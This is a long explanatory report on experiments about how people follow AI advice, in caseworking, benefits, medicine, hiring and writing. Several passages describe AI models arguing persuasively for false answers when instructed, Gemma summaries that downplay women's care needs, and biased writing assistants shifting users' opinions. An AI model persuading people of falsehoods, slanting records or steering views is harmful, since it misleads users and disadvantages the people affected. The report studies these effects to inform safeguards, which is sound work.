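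People followed AI advisers more than human ones. In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online got advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. Participants ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with the human in 65%. Both figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start.

The last conversation, in which the adviser always disagreed, is a fairer test of overreliance. GPT-5 persuaded 63% of people when it argued for a false answer, and human advisers persuaded 33%. For true answers, the figures were 78% and 65%. A good record clearly helped only the AI. After four right answers, people switched to its view 90% of the time, compared with 55% when half its earlier answers had been wrong. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be chance.

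This does not show that staff would believe a chatbot over an experienced colleague, because the human advisers were members of the public with no special knowledge. About half the time, they had to defend an answer they had not chosen. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's and used mathematics far less often. They did poorly with false answers mostly when they had first picked the true one, so they may have struggled to argue for something they did not believe, a difficulty the model did not have when instructed to argue for a false answer.

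### Who resists wrong answers

Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to open the chat and follow its wrong answers. People who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow the wrong answers. Wharton Executive Education sees the most danger where the keenest users of AI are also its least critical ones. An organisation that tests a tool on volunteers may therefore be testing it on its least sceptical staff.

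Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not. Only 3% of participants' ratings of their own knowledge were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about real experts. People who were more confident in a correct answer were harder to persuade. Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI adviser arguing for a false answer would persuade 82% of people who were 50% confident in the correct answer, and 60% of those who were 90% confident in it.

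### Consultants working with GPT-4 in 2023

Most of the people in these experiments were students or paid online participants. An earlier study, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group tasks much like their own work. Some used GPT-4 and others worked without AI. Few of them had much experience with such tools at the time. On a set of tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more of the work, finished about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more highly.

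The researchers chose another task so that the model would get it wrong. Consultants had to recommend which of a fictional company's brands to invest in, using financial data and notes from interviews. Details in the interviews changed the answer that the spreadsheet seemed to give. About 84% of consultants without AI got it right. Those with GPT-4 finished sooner but were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right. Lijo's break-even point of 48 minutes appears to come from this experiment, which implies that GPT-4 saved each consultant about nine minutes but added roughly one wrong recommendation in every five.

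"Jagged frontier" is the paper's term for the uneven boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks it does badly. AI can do one task well and another badly even when the two look equally hard to a person, so consultants could not easily tell from the work itself when to stop trusting the model. A debt adviser has the same difficulty if a tool summarises a long call well and then gets a simple date wrong.

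### What carries over to an office

Staff usually have stronger reasons to be careful than participants who earn 20 cents or nothing for a correct answer. They also know their work, and experiments with caseworkers, benefits examiners and doctors test how much that knowledge protects them from wrong AI answers. But checking is harder in an office. Anyone can test an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle in seconds, whereas a debt adviser may have to replay ten minutes of a call to confirm one figure. If people skip a check that takes seconds, they may well skip a longer one, unless the higher stakes make them more careful.

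The AI answers in these experiments also contained far more errors than most offices would tolerate, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The nearest match to a mostly reliable tool is the adviser in Jones's study that gave four right answers, with feedback, before a wrong one. 67% of students accepted that wrong answer. But the study used five short conversations in one sitting, so it can't show what happens after months with a tool that is nearly always right.

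Jones's adviser also had instructions to argue, whereas an ordinary draft letter does not argue with its reader. The one-line hints are closer to such a letter, and they persuaded between 6% and 25% of students. But those students had already reached a correct answer that they were sure of. A debt adviser who remembers the call is in a similar position. A manager who never heard it is more like the participants who were unsure of their answers, most of whom the AI persuaded whatever its track record. The experiments are therefore a further reason to have the person who took the call check the letter while they still remember the conversation.

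GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are old models by now, but that matters less here because the researchers dictated the wrong answers. The results show how people respond to an error, not how often a model makes one. Better models will give staff fewer wrong answers, but staff may be no better at catching the ones that remain.

They may even be worse at it if newer models argue for their wrong answers more consistently. On the questions that the fourth experiment reused, GPT-4.5 conceded that the participant was right in 4.6% of the conversations in which it had to argue for a false answer. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, though this may be partly because it follows instructions better.

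The consultants' 19-point loss depends more on when the study was done, because GPT-4 made those errors itself. A current model might read the interview notes correctly and help consultants with the same task. To repeat the study now, researchers would have to find a task that today's models get wrong but consultants can do, or insert the error themselves.

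## Experiments with caseworkers, benefits examiners and doctors

Expertise gives professionals only limited protection against wrong AI advice. In experiments, caseworkers and doctors did better when the advice was right and worse when it was wrong, sometimes on questions that most of their colleagues could answer without help. Benefits examiners in a Colorado trial liked their AI tool, but it made no measurable difference to the quality or speed of their work.

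### Food benefit questions in Los Angeles

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Government staff decide who qualifies, but many people first ask a caseworker at a nonprofit organisation. These caseworkers may deal with a dozen or more benefit programmes, so they can't be expert in all of them. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how a chatbot's suggestions affect caseworkers' answers. The experiment grew out of a chatbot that the company Nava was piloting with caseworkers.

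Gosciak and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about the kinds of cases that government staff often get wrong, and two SNAP auditors confirmed each answer. In mid-2025, 125 caseworkers with an average of four years' experience answered 45 questions each. A control group of 31 worked without suggestions, while the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question. The researchers generated the suggestions with GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, then kept the most helpful correct one for each question and, for 35 of the questions, a plausible wrong one. By choosing which to show, they could set a chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

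Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the questions right, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from guessing. Those with suggestions did better on average, even when the chatbot was poor. The middle column is an average weighted by the number of caseworkers at each level of accuracy.

| Chatbot quality | Suggestions that were right | Caseworkers' answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 49% |
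| Low (53–73% accurate) | 63% | 57% |
| Medium (80–93%) | 87% | 73% |
| High (96–100%) | 98% | 76% |

At every level of chatbot quality, caseworkers would have scored higher by copying the chatbot, so their review of each suggestion made the final answers less accurate. This doesn't justify copying in general, because people in an office don't know a tool's accuracy as exactly as these researchers did.

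The averages also don't show the effect of individual wrong suggestions. For the 35 questions with a wrong suggestion available, Gosciak and colleagues compared caseworkers who saw the wrong suggestion, the right one or none. They rated each question easy, medium or hard by how well the control group did on it. The last column, calculated from their results, is the share of suggestions that must be right for caseworkers to do as well with the chatbot as without it.

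| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | 36% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy from 75% to 30%, a 60% fall that the paper rounds up to two-thirds. A right suggestion added only ten percentage points. On hard questions, caseworkers had little accuracy to lose, and a right suggestion added 45 points. A chatbot that is right half the time would therefore raise accuracy on hard questions and lower it considerably on easy ones.

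Only four questions were easy, and the labelling method probably exaggerates the fall in accuracy. A question was more likely to count as easy if a few control caseworkers guessed it correctly by luck, so the 75% may be slightly too high. But the researchers had also picked three questions in advance to appear in every version of the test. On those, accuracy was 58% without a suggestion and 25% with a wrong one, so wrong suggestions clearly made caseworkers much less accurate.

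### One question worked through

In one question, a client over 60 who receives Social Security benefits wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment from her income. Deductions lower the income counted in the benefit calculation, which can raise the amount she receives. The caseworker has to decide whether this deduction is valid.

Travel to a medical appointment counts as a medical expense, but only some clients can deduct medical expenses, so the caseworker also has to check the card describing the client. This client is a senior, so the deduction is valid. It would not be valid for someone aged 22 to 59 with no legal disability. The client's sex and whether they have a job don't matter.

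Four questions in the test worked this way: the answer depended on certain details about the client. Without a suggestion, caseworkers got about 33% of them right. A correct suggestion raised this to 68%, and a wrong one lowered it to 7%. A wrong suggestion on such a question can be hard to spot because it may describe a real rule that applies to somebody else. In this example, a caseworker who accepted "medical expenses are not deductible" would be repeating a rule that holds for most working-age clients, and the client could lose money she was entitled to.

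### The "AI underreliance plateau"

Caseworkers' answers improved as the chatbot's suggestions did, but only up to a point. Their scores began to fall behind the chatbot's once it was about 80% accurate, and the gap was wide above 90%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", where people consistently perform below the quality of the AI help available to them.

Caseworkers with a high-quality chatbot got about 11 of the 45 questions wrong, although on average only one of the chatbot's 45 suggestions was wrong. So for about ten of those 11 mistakes, the chatbot had suggested the right answer and the caseworker chose a different one. On hard questions, caseworkers whose suggestions were all correct still got only 65% right.

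Gosciak and colleagues think the cause is a lack of trust. Their data also fit the simpler explanation that caseworkers couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones and accepted a fairly steady share of both. Caseworkers reported using about 70% of the suggestions. How often they agreed with the chatbot did not change significantly with its quality, and their estimates of its accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). Those who had often agreed with it on earlier questions were more likely to agree on the next. Someone who rejects three suggestions in ten out of habit will reject plenty of wrong ones from a poor chatbot, but nearly everything they reject from an excellent one will be right.

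There is stronger evidence that caseworkers are less accurate than a highly accurate chatbot than that their accuracy plateaus as the chatbot improves. The high-quality chatbot was 11 points more accurate than the medium-quality one, and caseworkers who had it were only three points more accurate, but just 17 people had the medium-quality chatbot. The individual scores fit a straight line at least as well as they fit the three quality bands, with caseworkers gaining a little over half a point for each extra point of chatbot accuracy. If the relationship is a straight line, there is no plateau, and caseworkers keep improving as the chatbot does, but by less.

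The rules of the test probably made both kinds of mistake more common than they would be at work. Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to use Google, a chatbot or other outside help, and the suggestions, unlike those of Nava's real chatbot, did not quote the policy they relied on. Caseworkers who doubted a suggestion could check it only against memory. With a policy manual open, they might have caught more wrong suggestions and accepted more right ones, but they may not have taken the time to look. The median caseworker spent under 40 seconds on a question, with or without a suggestion, and 37% failed a mid-test check that required reading an instruction carefully. However, those who failed the check were not reliably less accurate.

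Gosciak and colleagues consider it a much larger problem that caseworkers ignore correct suggestions than that they accept wrong ones, given how chatbots are likely to improve. This follows from their numbers, and it makes no difference to a client whether a wrong answer came from the chatbot or the caseworker. But the questions were deliberately difficult, and caseworkers said that only about half resembled their daily work. Staff usually answer routine questions correctly, so a chatbot has much less room to improve their answers and more room to make them worse. Nava's chatbot got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right, but only 76% when the researchers asked the same questions without answer options. It would presumably do better on easy questions, but an organisation would need to check this, because at 76% on easy questions it would do more harm than good.

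### Unemployment claims in Colorado

Much office work involves drafting text, which has no single right answer as a multiple-choice question does. Unemployment insurance in the United States pays people who lost a job through no fault of their own, so when someone has quit, an examiner must find out why. If a claimant mentions in passing that the workplace was understaffed and unsafe, the examiner has to ask enough to decide whether those conditions meet the legal test. Examiners call this fact-finding, and a poor set of questions can add weeks to a claim.

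Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built a tool for this task with Colorado's labour department and tested it in a randomised trial. The tool reads the claim and the employer's response, then suggests topics, such as an accusation that the claimant fell asleep on a night shift. The examiner picks topics or types an instruction, and the tool drafts questions that the examiner can edit. It ran on small versions of LLaMA 3, an open model from Meta, because the claims data could not leave the department's secure system. The researchers trained it on questions by the department's most experienced examiners.

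Eight examiners produced 788 drafts for old claims, using the tool in some weeks and working alone in others. Six reviewers from the department then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one they would rather send.

All eight examiners called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Yet the reviewers did not reliably prefer the drafts written with it. It saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance. It seemed to speed up the simplest claims, which were already quick, but on complicated ones the examiners spent the saved time editing. Drafts written with the tool also contained slightly more questions for claimants and employers, 4.3 on average against 3.8.

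Without a control group, the department could have reached the opposite conclusion and credited the tool with an improvement that examiners also made without AI. When reviewers compared the tool's unedited drafts with the questions the department had originally sent, they preferred the tool's in 54% of comparisons and the original in 31%, though with only 90 comparisons this could be chance. Reviewers also preferred the questions that examiners wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. These examiners may have been more skilled than average, or they may have taken more care because they had no backlog and knew they were being studied.

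Magesh and colleagues report no evidence of overreliance or underreliance. Examiners sent the tool's draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded it almost completely only 1% of the time. Reviewers clearly preferred the edited drafts to the tool's own, so the examiners were improving the drafts. But the researchers had planted no errors, so they couldn't measure how many an examiner would miss. An unchanged draft may have needed no changes, or it may have left out a question that would have decided the claim. If the edited draft left out the same question, reviewers comparing the two might not notice it was missing either.

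Two examiners seem to have benefited. They said the tool often raised topics they would otherwise have missed, and the reviewers strongly preferred the drafts they wrote with it. Their drafts had been weaker than their colleagues' without the tool, but the difference disappeared when they used it. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool could make decisions depend less on which examiner handles a claim. That would be valuable, particularly when an agency has to hire many new examiners in a recession, but two people are too few to establish it, and the researchers chose them after the trial based on their survey answers.

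Newer tools might produce an overall gain where the ones in this trial did not. The models were small and dated from 2024, and a stronger one might write drafts that need less editing. The examiners also weren't under the pressure of a real backlog, which might make a quick first draft more useful. But if they saved time by editing less, they would also be less likely to catch a bad draft.

### Doctors trained in the use of AI

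One common proposal is to train staff before giving them the tool. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors recruited in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Each had already completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can and cannot do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

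Each doctor had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other doctors scored each answer, without knowing which group it came from, on the possible diagnoses it listed, the evidence it gave for and against them, and the next steps it proposed.

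Doctors who received error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 8 to 20. The planted errors also lowered the share of cases in which the doctor's first-choice diagnosis was correct, from 90.5% to 76.1%.

The 14-point loss is an average across all six cases, so the loss was probably larger on the three where the advice was wrong. If the doctors did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, they lost about 28 points on the three with errors. Using the advice was voluntary, and only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. Those who did presumably lost more than the average.

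The trial shows that doctors can still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor in both groups had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or more. To find out, researchers would have to give the course to only some of the doctors, then give all of them the same faulty advice. The team later tested a way to make trained doctors more careful, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026).

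### Does it matter that the advice came from AI?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in a reply to the trial that wrong information of any kind would have this effect. A doctor who reads a mistaken diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also go wrong, and nobody would call that automation bias. Their objection to the design is sound, because Qazi and colleagues compared good AI advice with bad AI advice. The result shows that the content of advice affects doctors, but not that its source does.

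To settle the question, a trial would need to give one group of doctors wrong advice labelled as coming from an AI, and another group the same advice, word for word, labelled as coming from a human colleague. If doctors followed the AI's advice more often, the difference would measure automation bias. If they followed both equally often, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. Jones and colleagues' comparison of AI and human advisers does not answer the question, because the two did not give the same advice in the same words.

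The trial had no group of doctors working without advice, so we can't tell how much of the 14-point gap was harm. The comparison group had error-free AI advice, and some of the gap may be help that the other doctors did not get on three of their cases. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate trial in Pakistan, did include an unaided group. Its doctors scored 71.4% with an LLM and 42.6% without one. Doctors with ordinary LLM help scored 84.9% in the first trial, so the cases or the marking probably differed between the two. The 73.3% scored by doctors with partly wrong advice therefore can't be compared directly with the 42.6% scored by unaided doctors in Pakistan.

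In the separate trial, the LLM alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who used it. Like the Los Angeles caseworkers, these doctors gained a great deal from the AI but didn't use all of its help.

For a hospital manager, a misdiagnosis is equally serious whatever caused it, but the cause matters when choosing a safeguard. If doctors trust AI in particular too much, it makes sense to teach them about its weaknesses or label its advice clearly. If any plausible wrong answer misleads them, a label won't help much, and they might do better to write down their own diagnosis before reading any other.

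### Replies to patients' messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to everyday office work than the one in Pakistan, where doctors could ignore the AI and half the advice in the faulty group was wrong. In their experiment, the AI drafted replies, most drafts were fine, and someone had to approve each one. Patients in the United States often write to their doctors through a secure website called a patient portal, and many health systems now use AI to draft the answers.

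PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* describes an experiment with 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area. The doctors saw 18 messages from fictional patients, each with a drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of these, and only one of the 20 dealt with all four.

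Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only five of the 20 doctors noticed the danger to the child.

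At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the draft unedited, depending on the draft. So for every faulty draft, at least four doctors edited the text but left the error in. An organisation that counted edits as proof of review would have recorded those doctors as careful. For the same reason, the fact that examiners in the Colorado trial changed most of the drafts does not prove that they reviewed them carefully.

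Even so, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, 80% said it reduced their mental workload, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most drafts were sound. This fits the research on rare errors, although four faulty drafts in 18 is a high rate.

The experiment had no group of doctors writing their own replies, so it can't show how many errors the drafts caused. A doctor who hadn't kept up with vaccination guidance might have given the same outdated advice unaided. Doctors seem less likely to have missed the sick child's diabetic ketoacidosis unaided, because primary care doctors know the signs and the patient's message described them. For most of the 15 who missed it, the reassuring draft is the most likely reason. But they were reading about fictional patients in one sitting, and some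 might have recognised the danger in a child they knew, or taken more time over a reply that a real parent would read.

Doctors in real clinics also seem less willing to use the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots among them, doctors used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they used, and time savings were inconsistent. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports similar problems from a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, in which drafts often missed clinical context. In practice, doctors could therefore send a smaller share of faulty drafts unedited than Biro and colleagues found. That share could rise as drafts improve and doctors see less need to edit them.

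### Who benefits, who is misled and what protects them

AI helped most where people would otherwise have struggled. Correct suggestions helped the Los Angeles caseworkers most on hard questions, and doctors in Pakistan gained nearly 30 points on cases where unaided colleagues scored below half marks. In Colorado, only the two examiners with weaker drafts clearly improved. The other six already wrote good questions, and the tool gave them little beyond text to edit. An organisation can therefore expect more benefit from giving staff AI for unfamiliar problems than from adding it to work they already do well.

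Wrong advice does the most harm to people who would have been right without it, so an unreliable tool is not safe just because the staff using it are competent. On the easy SNAP questions, caseworkers answered three-quarters correctly without help, but a single wrong suggestion brought their accuracy close to that of guessing.

It is less clear whether experienced staff resist wrong advice better than junior staff. Gosciak and colleagues found that years of experience barely predicted a caseworker's score with the chatbot. But that score combines responses to right and wrong suggestions, so experienced caseworkers could have rejected more of both without their scores changing much. The caseworkers were also generalists with about four years in the job, and few said they knew the questions very well. Biro's doctors were fully qualified, and 19 of the 20 let at least one error through, but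 20 people are too few to compare new doctors with experienced ones. None of these trials randomly assigned people to training.

Professional knowledge helps only if people apply it to the case at hand. The doctors who sent the stomach-virus reply presumably knew what diabetic ketoacidosis looks like, but they needed to read the patient's message and form their own view before seeing the draft. The Colorado examiners had to choose topics before the tool wrote any questions, which may have made them think about the claim first. That could be one reason they edited so much, but Magesh and colleagues did not test a version of the tool without this step.

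Staff opinion was a poor guide to the benefits and risks. The examiners praised a tool that did not measurably improve their work, and most of the doctors in Biro's study thought the drafts were safe after approving dangerous ones. Three-quarters of the caseworkers who saw suggestions called them very or extremely helpful, although they couldn't tell an accurate chatbot from a poor one. All of these tools would have scored well in a satisfaction survey at the end of a pilot. Of these four experiments, only the one in Los Angeles included both planted wrong answers and a group working without AI.

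## Bias in AI drafts and recommendations, and whether people correct it

An AI summary can be accurate in every sentence and still describe women's needs as less serious than men's. This is the kind of fault called slant earlier, which most researchers call bias. Some researchers test the AI's output without involving staff, and they have found bias in some models but not in others. Others deliberately give people biased output to see whether they correct it, and people usually leave at least part of the bias in.

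### Care records with the sex swapped

More than half of England's local authorities use LLMs to support social workers, according to the London School of Economics statement *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025). Rickman's *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025) tested whether LLMs summarise the same person's needs differently when the person is described as a man or as a woman.

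The test began with assessments of older people's needs, each 200 to 500 words long, written by social workers in one London authority between 2010 and 2020. Rickman removed any that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because changing the person's sex would have changed the case. Meta's Llama 3 then corrected the spelling and rewrote each assessment for the opposite sex, changing "Mrs Smith" to "Mr Smith", for example. Rickman kept only pairs with the same number of sentences and of words in each sentence, not counting words such as "man" and "woman". That left 617 people, with an average age of 82.5.

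Four models summarised both versions of each record at six maximum lengths. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma were new in 2024, and two models from 2019, BART and T5, served as a comparison. This produced 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 matched pairs. (LSE's statement gives 29,616 pairs, which is double the real number.)

Rickman then compared the summaries' tone, how often they used words about themes such as physical health, and how often each word appeared. Both versions of a record contained the same facts, so a consistent difference between the men's and women's summaries had to come from the model. The word counts are better evidence than the tone scores, because the scores from the two tools used to measure tone barely correlated (0.09).

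### Gemma's summaries and Llama 3's

Llama 3's text about men and women did not differ significantly in themes or in the use of any individual word. Gemma's text mentioned health problems more often for men and described them more directly.

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 15,065 | 14,391 |
| Mental health terms | 3,623 | 3,351 |
| "Unable" | 373 | 276 |
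| "Complex" | 167 | 105 |
| "Disabled" | 18 | 1 |
| "Despite" | 478 | 753 |

One record described an 84-year-old living alone. In Gemma's summary of the male version, he "has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". Its summary of the female version reads: "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." Both summaries could be true of the same person, but a manager deciding whom to visit first would probably choose the man.

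Gemma mostly left things out of the women's summaries, rather than inventing problems for the men. Rickman searched all the models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a summary used a term that was not in the original record. In one pair, the man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications".

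The differences were modest on average, with Gemma using about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men. Some words also didn't fit the pattern well. For example, "able" appeared more often for men too. Style may explain part of the gap, because Gemma often opened women's summaries with a phrase such as "The text describes", which leaves less room for diagnoses in a short summary.

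The pattern does not seem to be limited to one authority's records. Rickman's working paper describes repeating the test on about 400 invented case notes. Gemma again mentioned health more for men, and Llama 3 again showed no significant difference. But Llama 3 may be more biased on other tasks, as Rickman cites research that found more gender bias when it wrote summaries based on Wikipedia.

No social worker used these summaries to make a decision, so the study can't show that any woman would have received less care. Rickman expects the summaries to matter most when the reader doesn't know the case, for example when a manager allocates it. Meeting the client should correct some of the first impression, though Rickman doubts that a meeting would correct all of it.

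### Tests of newer models

The versions of Gemma and Llama 3 in this test are now far behind the best models, and nobody seems to have published the same test on current ones. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (Akhras, Antaki and colleagues, 2026) also relies on older answers, collected from GPT-4o in July 2024.

Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University found chatbots gave less formal and less complex replies to language associated with women. Because this bias depends on how the user writes, it could affect clients who type questions into an advice chatbot as well as staff who use one to write letters.

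Older models showed gender bias in many tasks. The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* covers 16 studies that looked for it, and about 94% found it. In one, GPT-3.5 wrote recommendation letters that stressed assertiveness and achievement more for men than for women. The studies covered very different tasks, and a study that finds bias is probably easier to publish, so the 94% is not the chance that a given tool is biased. An organisation can't learn much about its own tool from an average across others, since two models of the same generation gave opposite results on the same care records. LSE notes that it is unclear which models English councils use.

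### Why one summary can't reveal the bias

Someone reading Mrs Smith's summary can't tell from it whether Gemma describes women differently from men, because they have no matching summary of a Mr Smith to compare it with. This is true even of a social worker who has just visited her and notices that the summary leaves out her poor mobility.

Rickman's counts show that a single summary reveals little about bias. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each sex. "Complex" appeared between four and five times per 100 summaries of men and about three times per 100 of women. Its absence from a woman's summary means almost nothing, because at least 95% of the men's summaries lack it too. A manager who read 50 summaries of each sex would expect to see it about twice for men and once or twice for women.

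By a standard statistical calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size would require roughly 2,000 summaries for each sex. Bigger differences would require fewer. The men and women would also need to have similar health problems, since real clients differ in more than their sex. Swapping the sex in the same record solves that problem, but staff reading their own caseload can't do it.

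A single matched pair isn't proof of bias either. Because LLM word choice is partly random, even an unbiased model would produce some differences between a man's summary and a woman's, as Rickman's working paper points out. The two summaries of the 84-year-old illustrate the bias, but the evidence for it is that similar differences recur across thousands of summaries. For the same reason, social workers who report slanted notes may be right about the notes they saw, but their reports can't establish how the tool treats a whole group.

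### Biased recommendations in hiring

Some bias is visible in a single decision, such as when an AI recommends both white candidates for a job and neither of the Black ones. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct such bias. They recruited 528 people online in the United States, who were not professional recruiters, and analysed 1,526 of their hiring decisions.

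Participants had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group, and the researchers had checked that these four were about equally well qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided him had to choose either two white candidates and one other or the reverse. Each participant first chose without AI, then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias copied how real language models had ranked such CVs. These are the estimates for high-status jobs, such as construction manager:

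| AI recommendations | Shortlists with a white majority |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% |
| Severely favoured white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favoured the other candidates | 25% |
| Severely favoured the other candidates | 9% |

People reproduced a moderately biased AI's preferences almost exactly, favouring white candidates 75% of the time when it favoured them about 74% of the time. Kyra Wilson says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." For high-status jobs, though, people mostly followed even obvious bias. When the AI recommended only one group, about nine in ten shortlists favoured that group.

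A low opinion of the AI gave people limited protection against its bias. When the AI was severely biased against white candidates for high-status jobs, the share of shortlists with a white majority still fell by about 45 percentage points among people who rated its recommendations as poor. Hiring experience made no clear difference. Taking an unconscious bias test beforehand seemed to shift choices by about 13% towards candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically reliable.

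These figures probably overstate how far a recruiter would follow a biased tool when one candidate is plainly better. The four main candidates were equally good, so following the AI was an easy way to break a tie and did not mean choosing a worse candidate. Some participants were not reading closely, since they picked the unqualified man in 15% of the original decisions, which Wilson and colleagues excluded. But real shortlists do contain close calls, and employers rely on human review to make them fairly. The University of Washington cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they rejected no applicant without human review.

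### Professionals told that an AI might discriminate

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran a similar experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The AI was a statistical prediction model, not an LLM.

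The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and decide how much to repay in a lending game. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to "hire" or lend to, earning more if that person performed well. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that took sex and nationality into account, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

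Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI's recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet the generic AI still reversed the direction of sex discrimination. Professionals working alone favoured women over otherwise similar men, but with the generic AI they favoured men. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality.

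Someone checking one of these choices would have seen nothing wrong, because a professional could reasonably have picked either applicant. But a small, consistent bias across thousands of choices was enough to put women at a disadvantage.

The professionals followed the AI much less closely than Wilson's participants did. They had money at stake, had stated their own preferences first and were comparing applicants who differed in education, income and interview score. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered. Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more if they had always followed either AI.

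An employer may also have a reason to prefer the discriminatory tool, because the generic AI predicted performance correctly about 91% of the time and the fair one about 85%. The researchers did not check these figures on a separate set of people. The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight is not enough and that organisations also need to monitor outcomes.

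### Writing assistants that change their users' opinions

A biased tool can also change what its users think, which makes them less likely to correct it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about 33% of the time, and their own judgements became more biased.

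Writing assistants can shift their users' opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant set up to argue for one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI, and they were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

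Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a larger study that followed in March 2026. More than 2,500 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty, some with an assistant that suggested how to finish their sentences. Those who had a biased assistant moved almost half a point towards its position on a five-point scale, as did those who accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

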